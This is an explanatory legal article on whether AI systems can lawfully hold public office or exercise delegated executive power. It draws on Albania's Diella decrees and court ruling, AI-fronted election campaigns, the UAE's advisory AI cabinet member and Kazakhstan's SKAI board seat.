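# Can an AI system lawfully hold public office or exercise delegated executive authority?

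## What are public office and delegated executive power?

A public office is a position created by law that carries some of the state's power and continues to exist after its holder leaves. Ministers and judges hold public offices. Executive power is the power to carry out the law, such as by collecting taxes, granting licences, awarding contracts, and paying or refusing benefits. The people who receive this power from a constitution or statute rarely use all of it themselves. They pass parts of it to others, which is called delegation.

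Whether an AI system can hold a public office and whether it can exercise power delegated by an office-holder or a statute are separate questions, though public debate tends to conflate them. A government can try either without the other. Australian agencies have automated decisions since 2001, and in 2023 some 275 public bodies in New South Wales reported using such systems, according to Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*, but this did not require making a computer program an official. Albania, by contrast, gave an AI system called Diella a place in its government. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that the court nevertheless stated in October 2026 that using AI cannot create or transfer public powers.

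### Office-holders, employees, delegates and tools

A transport minister holds an office because her position existed before she came and will exist after she resigns. English judges built their definition of an office around this point, and HMRC's *ESM2502*, a page from the British tax authority's staff manual, traces the definition through the cases. An early judge required a "permanent, substantive position" that existed independently of its holder. Later judges dropped strict permanence, and Lord Wilberforce required only a post that one person can vacate and a successor can fill.

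The ministry's bridge inspectors are employees. They may carry out duties that a statute imposes, but that does not make them office-holders. HMRC's *ESM2503* contrasts a dustman with the returning officer who runs an election. The dustman holds no office, even though the law requires the local council to collect refuse. The returning officer does, because the law establishes the post as well as the duties.

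Power is central to the American constitutional test for office but plays no part in the British tax test, under which a company secretary is an office-holder too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) concludes that a federal office must be a continuing position and must hold a portion of the government's sovereign powers, delegated by legal authority. That mostly means power to bind the government or third parties for the public's benefit. On this view, an adviser without legal authority doesn't hold an office, and neither does an ordinary contractor who sells the government goods or services.

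Laws against official wrongdoing define public office more broadly. In the United Nations Convention against Corruption, a "public official" is any person who holds a legislative, executive, administrative or judicial office, or who performs a public function as domestic law defines it. A British bill on misconduct in public office would extend to people who guard prisoners in privately run jails, according to the explanatory notes from the UK Parliament (2026). Roles that the bill does not list must meet three conditions: the Crown, a statute or a minister set up the body or office; the Crown or ministers make all or most of the appointments to it; and the person exercises functions of a public nature. Someone can therefore hold a public office under one statute but not another, so an argument that uses a definition from tax law to settle a constitutional point deserves suspicion.

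Suppose the minister signs a document that lets her director of procurement award contracts worth up to €100 million. The director is then a delegate. A delegate may be an office-holder or an employee, because the term describes a person's relation to a particular power, not their job. If the director lets her deputy use the power, that is subdelegation, which the law often restricts. The spreadsheet she uses to add up bidders' scores is a tool and holds no power. Its output binds nobody until a person with the power adopts it or a legal rule gives it effect.

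### Persons and legal capacity

Whether an AI system is a tool like the spreadsheet or could take the director's place depends partly on what the law means by a person. A natural person is a human being. A legal person is any being or body that can hold rights and duties in its own name, which includes human beings and many other entities. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) gives the example of Mary, a vet who sets up a one-woman company, Mary Inc., to keep her practice's money and debts separate from her own. Mary Inc. is a legal person that can own property and sign contracts, but it is not a natural person.

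However, a legal person such as a company always needs one or more natural persons to act for it in law when it does any of this, according to the glossary of COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing. For example, when Mary Inc. takes out a lease, Mary signs it on the company's behalf.

Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties and to perform acts with legal effect. Someone can have one of these abilities without the other, and Kurki warns that lawyers use the phrase for either. In the continental European tradition, a newborn baby has legal capacity because it can own things. In disability law, the phrase often means the power to make decisions about one's own affairs, which a baby lacks. A minister needs the capacity to perform acts with legal effect, because the work of the office consists of such acts.

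On one view that Kurki describes, a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, because that status can be given to virtually anything. But statutory language about rights can mislead. A Virginia law gives a delivery robot on a pavement the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian, and some scholars conclude that the robot therefore holds rights. Kurki doubts this and reads the wording as shorthand for applying the pedestrian rules to robots. The same statute also gives rights to bicycles, which supports Kurki's reading.

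Legal personhood alone would not establish that an AI system could hold public office. Mary Inc. has been a legal person since it was registered, but that does not mean it could be minister of transport. A computer's output can also have legal effect even if the computer is not a legal person, because a statute can treat that output as somebody else's decision.

### Delegation, discretion and attribution

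That last device is attribution, the legal step by which an act of a person or machine counts as the act of an office or authority. When the minister delegates a power, the director holds it and decides for herself, but attribution need not transfer any power. In British law, a civil servant's decision counts as the minister's own under the Carltona principle, and the case summary *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants* states that the official's act in that case "was not a delegated act". The difference matters for AI because delegation needs a recipient that can receive a legal power, and it is doubtful whether software can, whereas attribution needs only a rule connecting the software's output to an authority that already has the power.

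Discretion is a power to choose between lawful outcomes, as opposed to a duty to apply a rule with one correct result. Most decisions mix the two. Suppose, for example, that a ministry wants forty kilometres of road built and three companies bid. Alder asks for €50 million, Birch for €54 million and Cedar for €61 million. The published criteria give up to 60 points for price and up to 40 for quality, which covers the engineering plan and the safety record. The ministry calculates each price score by dividing the lowest bid by the company's bid and multiplying by 60.

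| Bidder | Price points | Quality points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60.0 | 24 | 84.0 |
| Birch | 55.6 | 34 | 89.6 |
| Cedar | 49.2 | 36 | 85.2 |

Birch wins. The price scores are arithmetic, but the quality scores depend on judgement. A different evaluator might reasonably have given Alder's plan 30 points instead of 24, and Alder would then have won with 90. This is why the Australian Commonwealth Ombudsman, in 2025 guidelines summarised by Government News, advises agencies that before automating a decision they should work out whether it involves judgement or discretion and take legal advice.

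Alder offered the lowest price but came last, and it wants to complain. It should be able to, because countries that have joined the United Nations convention commit to maintaining an effective system of review and appeal. They also commit to basing public contracts on objective criteria set in advance, partly so that others can check the result. Whom Alder can complain about depends on how much of the work a machine did.

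### Five levels of machine involvement

The lowest level is advice. Software checks the bids for missing documents, summarises the engineering plans and perhaps suggests quality scores. The director reads this output and the bids, then picks Birch. Legally, she makes the decision, using power the minister delegated to her, and Alder sues the ministry. Whether the claim names the minister, the ministry or the state varies by country. Alder cannot sue the software, which is not a legal person. A claim against the firm that supplied the software would be difficult because the firm made its promises to the ministry, not to Alder.

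At the next level, the software scores all three bids and drafts the award letter, and the director signs it. Formally, she still decides and the ministry is still the defendant. But Alder can now argue that the law gave the quality judgement to the director and she never made it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal laws, already treats both levels as automation. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025) applies the term "automated decision making" to summaries, data matching and recommendations as well as to systems that make the decision outright.

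A decision can also be fully automated but open to later review. Suppose the system sends Birch the award notice at midnight, before any human has looked at the scores. If a statute attributes the system's output to the minister, the minister has made the decision, even without knowing about it, and Alder sues the ministry as before. If no rule does so, Alder can argue that nobody with the power to award the contract has awarded it, and that Birch's notice has no legal effect. Australian drafters try to link such decisions to a named person or office. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) requires the legislation to specify who may arrange for the use of a system, inevitably someone senior such as the minister or the head of the department, and the legislation usually also specifies who controls the system.

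Alder can also ask an official to reconsider and replace the machine's decision. But Birch then stands to lose a €54 million contract and will want a review of its own. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells departments to consider whether the replacement decision is subject to merits review, which examines afresh whether a decision was right, not only whether it was lawful.

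A fully automated final decision removes that official, so no one in the ministry has the power to change the notice once it goes out. The law can still attribute the decision to the minister, who then answers for an award she could not have stopped. Alder can challenge the decision only in court, again with the ministry as defendant. If the statute also barred court review, Alder would have no one to sue, and a country that has joined the UN convention would find it hard to reconcile that with its promise of effective review.

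Kurki's scale for AI systems that make contracts fits these cases fairly well. Under "assimilation", the law treats whatever the system does as the act of its owner or operator. Under "dependency", the system's acts have effect but someone can cancel them, and under "independency", nobody can. Kurki had commerce in mind, however, and a ministry, unlike a shop, needs legal authority for the power it uses, whether a person or an AI system uses it.

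At the highest level, the AI system holds the office itself. It is the minister of transport, and the award is its own official act, with no human office-holder to whom the law could attribute it. Alder could probably still sue the ministry, because the office and its obligations do not depend on who fills it. But personal answerability would be lost. Under the British bill on misconduct, according to the UK Parliament's notes, the Crown cannot be criminally liable but its servants can. The bill does not affect the civil claim for misfeasance in public office, which can be brought against officials who knowingly abuse their powers. An AI minister without legal personality would have no money to pay damages and could not go to prison.

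Tenure and the levels below it do not imply each other. An AI minister might only sign what human officials had decided, and a program could issue final awards for years without holding any office. Even the human director's status can be unclear. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026), an "Officer of the United States" must hold a continuing position and exercise "significant authority", and the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether or when the power to award contracts qualifies.

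### Three senses of "can"

Someone who objects that an AI system "cannot" award the road contract may mean that current statutes and cases do not allow it, which a legislature might quickly change. They may instead mean that the award would be lawful only after parliament passed an ordinary statute, for example one that attributes the system's awards to the minister. The strongest version of the objection is that an ordinary statute would not be enough because the constitution would have to be amended first.

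How much these senses differ depends on the country. In the United States, passing a statute is very different from amending the Constitution. The U.S. Department of Justice holds that Congress cannot exempt federal bodies from the Appointments Clause, the constitutional provision on how officers are appointed, even by setting them up as corporations. If the clause were found to require a human officeholder, only a constitutional amendment could remove that requirement. In the United Kingdom, Parliament can change constitutional rules by ordinary Act, so the second and third senses are nearly the same.

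The answer therefore differs by level and by legal system. Using software to check Alder's paperwork rarely needs a new law in any country. Letting it send the award without a human may need a statute, and constitutions differ in how much that statute can achieve. Making the software the minister also raises the question of who is eligible for office.

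## What happened when Albania named an AI system a minister?

In January 2025 Albania's National Agency for Information Society, which runs the state's digital systems, added a virtual assistant called Diella to e-Albania, the government website where citizens apply for official documents. Diella answered questions and guided people through applications. It later gained an animated figure with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. At this stage Diella was an ordinary tool, so there was no need to ask whether the constitution allowed it.

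On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would join his new cabinet and take charge of public procurement. He said that decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella in stages, and that tenders would then be completely free of corruption. The Constitutional Court later found that Diella had received neither a seat in the government nor the power to decide who gets public contracts, and largely for that reason it left the decrees in force.

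### The wording of the decrees

In Albania the president appoints the prime minister and then, on the prime minister's proposal, the other ministers. President Bajram Begaj therefore signed two decrees, and both contain a passage on Diella. According to the court's statement, reproduced in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the passages are article 2 of decree no. 331 of 12 September 2025, which appointed the prime minister, and the second sentence of article 1, point 1, of decree no. 333 of 15 September, which appointed the Council of Ministers.

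The first entry in the Albanian Government's English-language cabinet list names Rama as prime minister and adds that he "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of Diella, which it calls a virtual ministry for AI. The clause about Diella appoints nobody, whereas the next entry names Belinda Balluku as deputy prime minister and minister of infrastructure and energy.

Descriptions of what the decrees set up varied. The government's English text refers to a virtual "ministry", while the court's reasons discuss a "virtual minister". Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* reported sixteen ministries plus a virtual one headed by an AI "minister". The constitutional objections to each differ because a minister is a person in an office and a ministry is an organisation, but the court ultimately rejected both descriptions.

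### A speech on the prime minister's time

Albanian Times reports that the president signed the cabinet decrees in half the time the constitution allows. Parliament met for the confidence vote on Thursday 18 September, and Rama used part of his speech to show a video address by Diella. According to *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, an article in the newspaper Koha, he justified this by pointing out that the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities, and he treated the address as part of his own speaking time. In the video, the avatar said it was hurt that people had called it unconstitutional. Opposition deputies protested, and the government won the vote with 82 of the 140 seats.

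A minister can address parliament in her own right, but Rama presented Diella's address as part of his own. So even on the day of Diella's debut, the government based its procedural case for Diella on the prime minister's position, not on any position Diella held.

The simplest constitutional objection is that Diella was ineligible. Under Article 103 of the Albanian constitution, anyone who can be elected to parliament can become a minister, but only adult citizens can be elected. A program has no citizenship, and no age in the relevant sense. If the decrees made Diella a minister, they seem to have broken this rule.

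The opposition Democratic Party's deputies also argued, according to the court's summary, that the president had created a new kind of ministerial body and had given the prime minister a responsibility that came from neither the constitution nor a statute. They said this intruded on the powers of other constitutional bodies and bypassed the guarantees that surround a minister's appointment. This argument would apply even if Diella were only a tool, because it concerns what the president may put in a decree.

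### The case before the Constitutional Court

Thirty-nine deputies asked the court to strike out the two passages. Bringing such a case requires a fifth of parliament, or 28 deputies. The judges considered the case on the written documents on 26 May 2026, ruled on 8 October and published their reasons on 9 November, almost fourteen months after the decrees.

Rama continued to present Diella as a virtual colleague while the case was pending. *Çfarë mendon Diella për kolegët?*, by the commentator Dervishi (2026), describes an exchange in August in which the prime minister asked Diella what it thought of its fellow ministers as the education minister, Mirela Kumbaro, came into view. The system's reply described her as a colleague with valuable experience in public service and praised cooperation between ministries. Dervishi remarks that the answer befitted a member of the cabinet. The exchange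 had no legal consequence, but it illustrates how much the government's presentation of Diella differed from the position the court was about to take.

The court first noted that it had never ruled on artificial intelligence before. It then set out the general principle that using AI cannot change the constitutional and legal order governing the exercise of public powers, responsibility and accountability. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers. The court derived this from the rule of law and the principle of legality, under which a public body may do only what the law authorises.

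Each of the four verbs rules out a different argument. A ministry without authority to award a contract does not gain it by installing Diella. A ministry whose authority stops at €1 million cannot award €5 million because the software recommends it. If the ministry does have the authority, running the tender through Diella neither transfers that authority to the software nor replaces the ministry's own exercise of it with the software's output. The court addressed the effect of using a technology, but did not say what a statute could achieve by expressly giving legal effect to a computer's output.

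The rest of the statement is about jurisdiction. Article 131(1) of the constitution lists the kinds of case the court may hear, and the judges compared the petition with the three that might have covered it (letters c, ç and e).

Under letter c, the court can review whether the normative acts of central and local bodies comply with the constitution. Normative acts lay down general rules, as regulations do, so an ordinary appointment does not qualify. The judges accepted that the words about Diella could have a legal effect on one individual, the prime minister. But they found that the words did not independently create powers or structures, and that their effect was in any case not normative.

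The court's holding that the decrees created no new structure goes further than a finding about jurisdiction normally would. It answers much of the deputies' main complaint, which was that the decrees had created such a structure, even though the court declined to review that complaint.

**Letter ç** covers disputes between branches of government. The court agreed with the deputies that a dispute over powers can exist even if the bodies involved deny it, because the test is the nature of the powers and the effect of one body's conduct on another's. But the deputies still lost. Whoever brings the case must be one of the bodies in conflict or have suffered direct harm, and a group of deputies met neither condition. If the decrees took powers from parliament, parliament itself would presumably have to bring the case, and Rama's party has the majority there.

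Under letter e, the court can examine whether officials of constitutional bodies are eligible, whether they hold incompatible posts, and whether their election was valid. It confirmed that this power covers ministers, but found no actual constitutional office-holder whose eligibility it could check, whatever terms the decrees used.

### A program without legal capacity

Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), which draws on the state news agency, quotes the central passage on eligibility from the court's full reasons. According to the court, the virtual minister is an AI program that "does not in itself represent a real natural person" with legal capacity and the capacity to act independently. It therefore has no rights of its own that would make it an independent party in civil or administrative dealings. The court concludes that the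 rules on eligibility, incompatible functions and verification of election do not apply to it.

Albanian law uses separate terms for the ability to hold rights and the ability to perform legal acts, and the court found that Diella has neither ability. Nobody could act for Diella as a guardian acts for a baby, because Diella has no rights to exercise.

The judges then asked whether Diella might be a ministry. A ministry in Albania is a legal person with an organisational structure, its own assets and legal responsibility for its actions. The judges found that Diella had none of these features. They described it as a platform for processing data in public procurement and tender procedures. That puts it at the lowest level of machine involvement, a tool, although its title belongs to the highest.

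Aleksi's (2026) article for the public broadcaster RTSH, *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*, reports two further conclusions: creating the platform falls within the prime minister's competence, and Diella exercises no public functions. If so, Rama didn't need the decrees to create the platform, and the disputed words had very little legal effect beyond attaching his name to the project.

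### Do the decrees stand because Diella is not a minister?

The opposition argued that the decrees were unconstitutional because a program cannot be a minister. The court agreed that Diella was not a minister, and the petition failed for that reason, because there was no appointment to review. The court ruled only on what it could hear, and it left the decrees in force without declaring that a president may appoint software to the cabinet. Headlines saying that it "upheld" an AI minister are therefore wrong.

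By this reasoning, if the president had appointed a sixteen-year-old, the court could have examined her eligibility and annulled the appointment, because she is a natural person. The court cannot examine a program's eligibility, because a program is not a natural person. The eligibility rule therefore looks badly designed, since a program falls much further short of the same requirements.

The court could reasonably answer, though, that eligibility rules exist to keep unqualified people away from power. The sixteen-year-old would have signed orders and voted in cabinet, and people would have had to obey her. If Diella has no such power, the rules have nothing to protect against, and a court that reviews legal acts need not correct a misleading title. The ruling is therefore sound only as long as its factual premise is true, which is that Diella processes data and humans decide.

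That premise was more doubtful than the outcome suggests, because Rama had announced that Diella would take over tender decisions. The deputies challenged the decrees partly because of that plan, while the court assessed the legal effect of their wording. If an official ever defends an award by saying that Diella made it, the deputies can cite the court's reasoning, which contradicts that defence.

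Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to Zëri, they argued that the court should have struck the provisions down as incompatible with the constitution. A judge can only reach that result after finding that the court may review the provisions, so the dissenters also disagreed with the majority about jurisdiction. The strength of their position is that it reads the decrees literally, since a president who uses the term "minister" in an appointment decree can be expected to mean it. Its weakness is that the court would have had to annul a sentence that the majority found had almost no practical effect.

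### Who could challenge a tender?

The ruling leaves the most practical question open. Suppose Alder, the road builder that bid lowest and lost, loses again in Albania after Diella has scored the bids. If officials at the contracting authority, the public body buying the road, read the scores and choose the winner, little is new. Alder can complain to the Public Procurement Commission, which reviews tenders, and then go to court. It can argue that the scores were wrong or that the officials followed them without question.

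Now suppose that Diella's scores determine the winner and the award goes out before any official has considered it. By the court's principle, the power to award never passed to Diella. The award must then be either an act of the contracting authority or invalid, and the court did not have to say which. The decree does not resolve this either. It makes Rama responsible for the system's establishment and functioning, but he is not the contracting authority for the road, and being responsible for a system is not the same as being the legal author of everything it produces.

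Alder would be better placed than the deputies to take the question to court, because it would have lost a contract. After exhausting its other remedies, it could also try the Constitutional Court's separate procedure for individual complaints. It would need to show a breach of a fundamental right, and a scoring error might not be one.

The court's finding that Rama could create the platform also does not settle how officials may use it. The Albanian Helsinki Committee and the research organisation SCiDEV (KShH and SCiDEV, 2025) concluded in December 2025 that the state had introduced Diella without a clear legal basis or a full analysis of the risks to human rights. They made the same criticism of AI in "smart city" projects and in aligning Albanian law with EU law. The state's methodology for AI was non-binding guidance, which they thought created legal uncertainty for high-risk systems.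 A national AI strategy was still a draft. The court's finding does not answer this criticism, because a bidder needs to know what the system may do with its bid and how to contest the result.

The judges also did not decide whether parliament could pass a law attributing Diella's output to a ministry, or whether a constitutional amendment could make a program eligible for office, because no such law or amendment was before them.

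### Diella's record in procurement

The court's reasons describe Diella as a tool for processing procurement data and identify no tender that it awarded in its own name. If the court is right that Diella exercises no public functions, the transfer of tender decisions that Rama promised had not legally happened by the time of the ruling. Officials may still rely heavily on Diella's output in practice.

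By November 2026, the government's plans had moved on to a second assistant, "Gjoni", and a centralised purchasing model, in which one body buys on behalf of many. Centralisation could make responsibility easier to trace, since a losing bidder would face a single authority. It would also make errors more serious, because a fault in one scoring system could affect purchases across the administration.

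In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors secured house arrest for the director of the agency that built Diella and for her deputy, whom they suspected of rigging tenders. House arrest at that stage is not a finding of guilt, and the suspicions concerned the agency's contracts, not Diella's output. They still bear on Rama's argument for the system because, although nobody can bribe a program, bidders can bribe the people who choose its data, set its criteria and control access to it.

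Bisha, the actor, has sued over the use of her face and voice. She had agreed to their use for the e-Albania assistant, but says she did not agree to their use for a government minister. Her case depends on consent and image rights, so it can succeed or fail without affecting the decrees. The ruling does affect whom she can sue, because a program without legal capacity cannot be a defendant. Her claim has to be against the people or bodies that use the figure. The decree refers to Rama's responsibility for Diella's "functioning", but political responsibility for a project does not by itself make a prime minister liable for damages.

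## Where else have AI systems been given seats, votes or candidacies?

Albania's decrees gave Diella a title but no legal power. Elsewhere, campaigners have tried to enter AI systems in elections, and governments have offered them places in a cabinet and on company boards. Most of these systems gained only publicity. A few were allowed to contribute to discussions among voting members, and one may have been given a vote.

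### Candidates in name only

A mayoral candidacy in Cheyenne, Wyoming, is unusually well documented because election officials put their reasons in writing. In 2024 a resident, Victor Miller, entered the race and promised that an AI persona would make his decisions if he won. He called it VIC, for "Virtual Integrated Citizen", and called himself its "meat avatar", meaning that he would hold the office and carry out the bot's decisions.

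Miller gave the candidate's name as "Vic" on the city's form, which told candidates to write their names as they wanted them to appear. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK* (2024), the city clerk let the entry stand because she believed only county or state officials could interfere with that choice. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, urged her to reject the application. Straight Arrow News' *AI-assisted mayoral candidate in Wyoming sparks legal questions* reports his argument that a candidate must be a qualified elector, who must be a "real person".

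In July, Debra Lee, the clerk of Laramie County, which includes Cheyenne, put Miller on the ballot under his own name and kept VIC off it. In *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller*, Lee (2024) wrote that VIC could not run because it was not a registered voter. Wyoming law may let a candidate use the name by which he is generally known. But Miller had made his separation from the program central to his campaign and had repeatedly told reporters about it, so he was not generally known as VIC.

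Miller finished fourth of six in the primary. When he conceded, he called himself "the first person to put artificial intelligence directly on the ballot", according to Fox News' *Wyoming mayor's race sees AI candidate curveball*, but Lee's ruling shows that he had not done so.

Miller tried again in May 2026, seeking the Republican nomination to the US Senate under the single name "Victor". Gray's office told him to resubmit the form and confirm that he was a qualified elector. KOWB's *Artificial Intelligence Run For Wyoming U.S. Senate Seat Rejected* reports that he never did, and that he asked a federal court for an urgent order instead. *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot* (McFarland, 2026) lists eleven claims in Miller's complaint, including compelled speech and unequal treatment. Miller said that no other candidate in Wyoming's 2026 primaries had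 been asked to confirm that they were a person.

Judge Alan B. Johnson rejected the challenge in a decision dated 29 May, according to KOWB. McFarland still described the case as ongoing on 4 June, which could be right if the judge refused only the urgent order. The lawsuit was a poor test of whether an AI system may stand for office, because its claims concerned the rights of Miller, a human who said he met every qualification.

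Miller's nephew Landon made the same pledge to VIC in 2026 and filed for a seat on Cheyenne's city council. He appeared on the list under his own name, as one of nine candidates in his ward. Wyoming's officials have therefore restricted who can file and under what name, but they have not stopped a human candidate from promising to obey a chatbot. A winner who made that promise would hold the office and cast the votes himself.

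Candidates elsewhere have used the same arrangement. In the 2024 British general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as the human behind "AI Steve", an avatar that talked to voters and collected their policy ideas. If elected, Endacott himself would have been the member of parliament. In 2023, the lawyer Andrew Gray stood in northern England as an "AI-powered" candidate, promising to consult voters through the opinion-gathering software Polis. In 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, with posters that showed a robot. The figure for Gray comes from Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, and the figure for Miller comes from KOWB.

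| Election | Campaign | Candidate in law | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama, 2018 | "AI mayor" | Michihito Matsuda | about 4,000 |
| UK parliamentary by-election, 2023 | "AI-powered" candidate | Andrew Gray | 99 |
| Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | AI Steve | Steve Endacott | 179 |
| Cheyenne mayoral primary, 2024 | VIC | Victor Miller | 327 |

Miller's 327 votes were about 3% of the total. These figures are a weak guide to how many people want an AI system in office, because voters who liked the software could only vote for the human candidate.

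Two earlier projects never reached a ballot. Kayser-Bril describes a 2017 petition to enter Alisa, a virtual assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, in Russia's presidential election, and finds no sign that the petition's organiser tried to submit the candidacy. In New Zealand, researchers presented a chatbot called SAM as a future representative and did not rule out having it run for office. The project stopped posting on social media in March 2018, two years before the next general election.

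### Advisory seats

Governments can give software a political role without an election. In March 2023 Romania's prime minister introduced Ion, an "AI councillor" that was supposed to analyse and summarise what citizens wanted. He demonstrated it in a live conversation that Kayser-Bril writes later turned out to have been staged. Ion's website stopped responding in early 2025.

The United Arab Emirates has made a more serious attempt. On 20 June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the country's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that its National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the cabinet in January 2026. The system would have the same role on the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. According to the Dubai Media Office, its tasks would include supporting decisions and analysing them in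 real time.

The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reports that Sheikh Mohammed made the announcement in a post on X and said the president had approved it. Whatever legal instrument lies behind the post, the system was announced only as an advisory member. The same announcement created a Ministry of Foreign Trade under a human minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi. The AI system received no ministry, and none of its announced tasks requires a vote.

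The Abu Dhabi investment group International Holding Company had already created a post of "AI observer" for a system called Aiden Insight, which follows board discussions and offers data and suggestions (Ospanov, 2025, *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*). An observer in a boardroom is in much the same position as an advisory member of a cabinet, since in both cases people hear the advice and then decide.

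The Emirati plan seems to have gone ahead. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that the system has been on the boards of federal bodies since January 2026, and Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes its membership in the present tense. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed renamed the Ministerial Development Council the AI and Development Council and, according to the Dubai Media Office, put it in charge of supervising projects that expand AI use in federal government. An AI system was therefore due to advise the body that supervises these projects. These reports are decent evidence that officials have installed the system, but they don't show how often ministers consult it or change a decision because of it.

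### A vote in Kazakhstan

In the cases from Tama to Abu Dhabi, a human held any legal position there was, and the software supplied advice or publicity. Kazakhstan is an exception.

On 26 September 2025, an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna, a Kazakh state holding company with assets of $96 billion. The company controls the national railway, the electricity grid operator and much of the country's oil, gas and uranium industry, and the prime minister chairs its board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presents SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, runs on a supercomputer inside the country, and analyses regulations and the board's decisions back to 2008.

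The government is the fund's only shareholder and elects its directors. In December 2025 it elected a human, Yerbolat Dossayev, by decree no. 1118 (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025). According to Ospanov, SKAI also got its seat through a shareholder decision, followed by a notice to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that it had joined as an independent director. So there was a formal legal act concerning the system itself, whereas Albania's decree attached Diella to the prime minister's responsibilities.

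If that act was valid, SKAI needs no further authority to vote, because Article 58 of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies gives each board member one vote. However, Article 54 allows only individuals to be members, which Ospanov reads to mean natural persons.

When a minority shareholders' association raised the matter, the fund cited article 8 of the special statute that governs it, under which the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov finds this unconvincing because the article specifies who elects the directors but not who may be one. General company law also still applies unless the special statute provides otherwise. If the fund were right, Ospanov adds, the government could presumably elect another company as a director, which Kazakhstan's domestic law does not permit either. Ospanov's argument is stronger, because a power to choose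 directors doesn't normally include a power to ignore the qualifications for the job.

Voting also raises a legal problem, because a director may not transfer his functions to anyone else. The board often votes by written ballot without meeting. Someone has to load SKAI's documents and submit its ballot, and a court might treat that as a forbidden transfer. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records SKAI taking part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election. The board met in person only five times in 2025, so SKAI must have taken part in at least one written vote. The attendance table does not show how SKAI voted.

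SKAI is one of eight board members, and the board decides by simple majority. If the seven humans split four to three, SKAI could create a tie by siding with the three. The board decides on bond issues, share sales and large borrowings, so an investor might reasonably want to know whether its decisions are valid.

Few people could bring the question to court, though. Ospanov explains that a director who missed the meeting or voted against a decision can challenge it if it breached the rules, and a shareholder can challenge a decision that infringes the company's rights or the shareholder's own. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which put SKAI on the board. Ospanov, who is concerned with investors, advises those who deal with the fund to get written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision that SKAI took part in.

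Official descriptions of the seat have since become more modest. In a draft listing document on the site of HKEX, the Hong Kong stock exchange operator, Kazakhstan's national railway company calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis". Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members but not as one of the four independent directors, although the earlier stock exchange notice had called it one. The fund has still kept SKAI on the board. In May 2026, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) said the board had eight people, which is correct only if SKAI is counted.

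On 11 November 2026 anti-corruption officers detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, who had praised SKAI's arrival as the moment when technology and people began to decide together. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev replaced the leadership on 1 December and wants reform proposals within a month. Tokayev also complained of ineffective boards and poor transparency in procurement, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). SKAI was supposed to improve transparency, but many of these problems are older than SKAI, so they are weak evidence of whether it works. The reform may determine whether SKAI keeps its seat.

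Even if SKAI's vote were valid, its position would not be equivalent to a minister's. SKAI is a company director whose powers come mainly from company law, although the state owns the company and the company writes procurement rules that its suppliers must follow. The government that elected SKAI can also remove it. Kazakhstan has shown that if nobody with the right to sue has much reason to do so, a government can put software on a board and count it as a member for more than a year, apparently against the wording of its own statute.

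## Must a minister or official be a human being?

The AI system SKAI sits on a company board in Kazakhstan, although the country's company law allows only individuals to be directors. Constitutional rules on ministers are usually less direct. None in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom or Albania states outright that a minister must be a human being. Albania's constitution excludes software by implication, because it requires ministers to be eligible for parliament. The rules in the other three countries are mostly written on the assumption that candidates are human, and regulate which humans may serve. A government that wants an AI minister has to repeal an exclusion like Albania's, but where a human minister is only assumed, it can try to argue that the rules allow an AI.

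### Citizenship, age and eligibility to stand

The strictest rules apply to heads of state. An American president must be a natural-born citizen who is at least 35 and has lived in the country for 14 years, according to the legal information site FindLaw. An Albanian president must be a citizen by birth who is at least 40 and has lived in the country for ten years, according to the Constitute Project's English text of the constitution.

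Software fails these tests, and even a sympathetic legislature could not easily change that. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but a grant of citizenship does not make the recipient a citizen by birth. *Ai for President?*, a law-journal piece set in an imagined future, describes an AI president called Letni that wins a war and governs for decades. The greatest controversy of Letni's career is still its decision to run, because constitutional scholars doubted that it qualified.

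Under the American clause, "No Person except a natural born Citizen" is eligible for the presidency. Read literally, this prohibition doesn't cover a program if a program is not a person. An American court would probably reject that reading, since it would exclude most humans from the presidency but allow any object to hold it. Albania's Constitutional Court started from a similar premise about Diella, Zëri reported, but it also found that Diella held no office.

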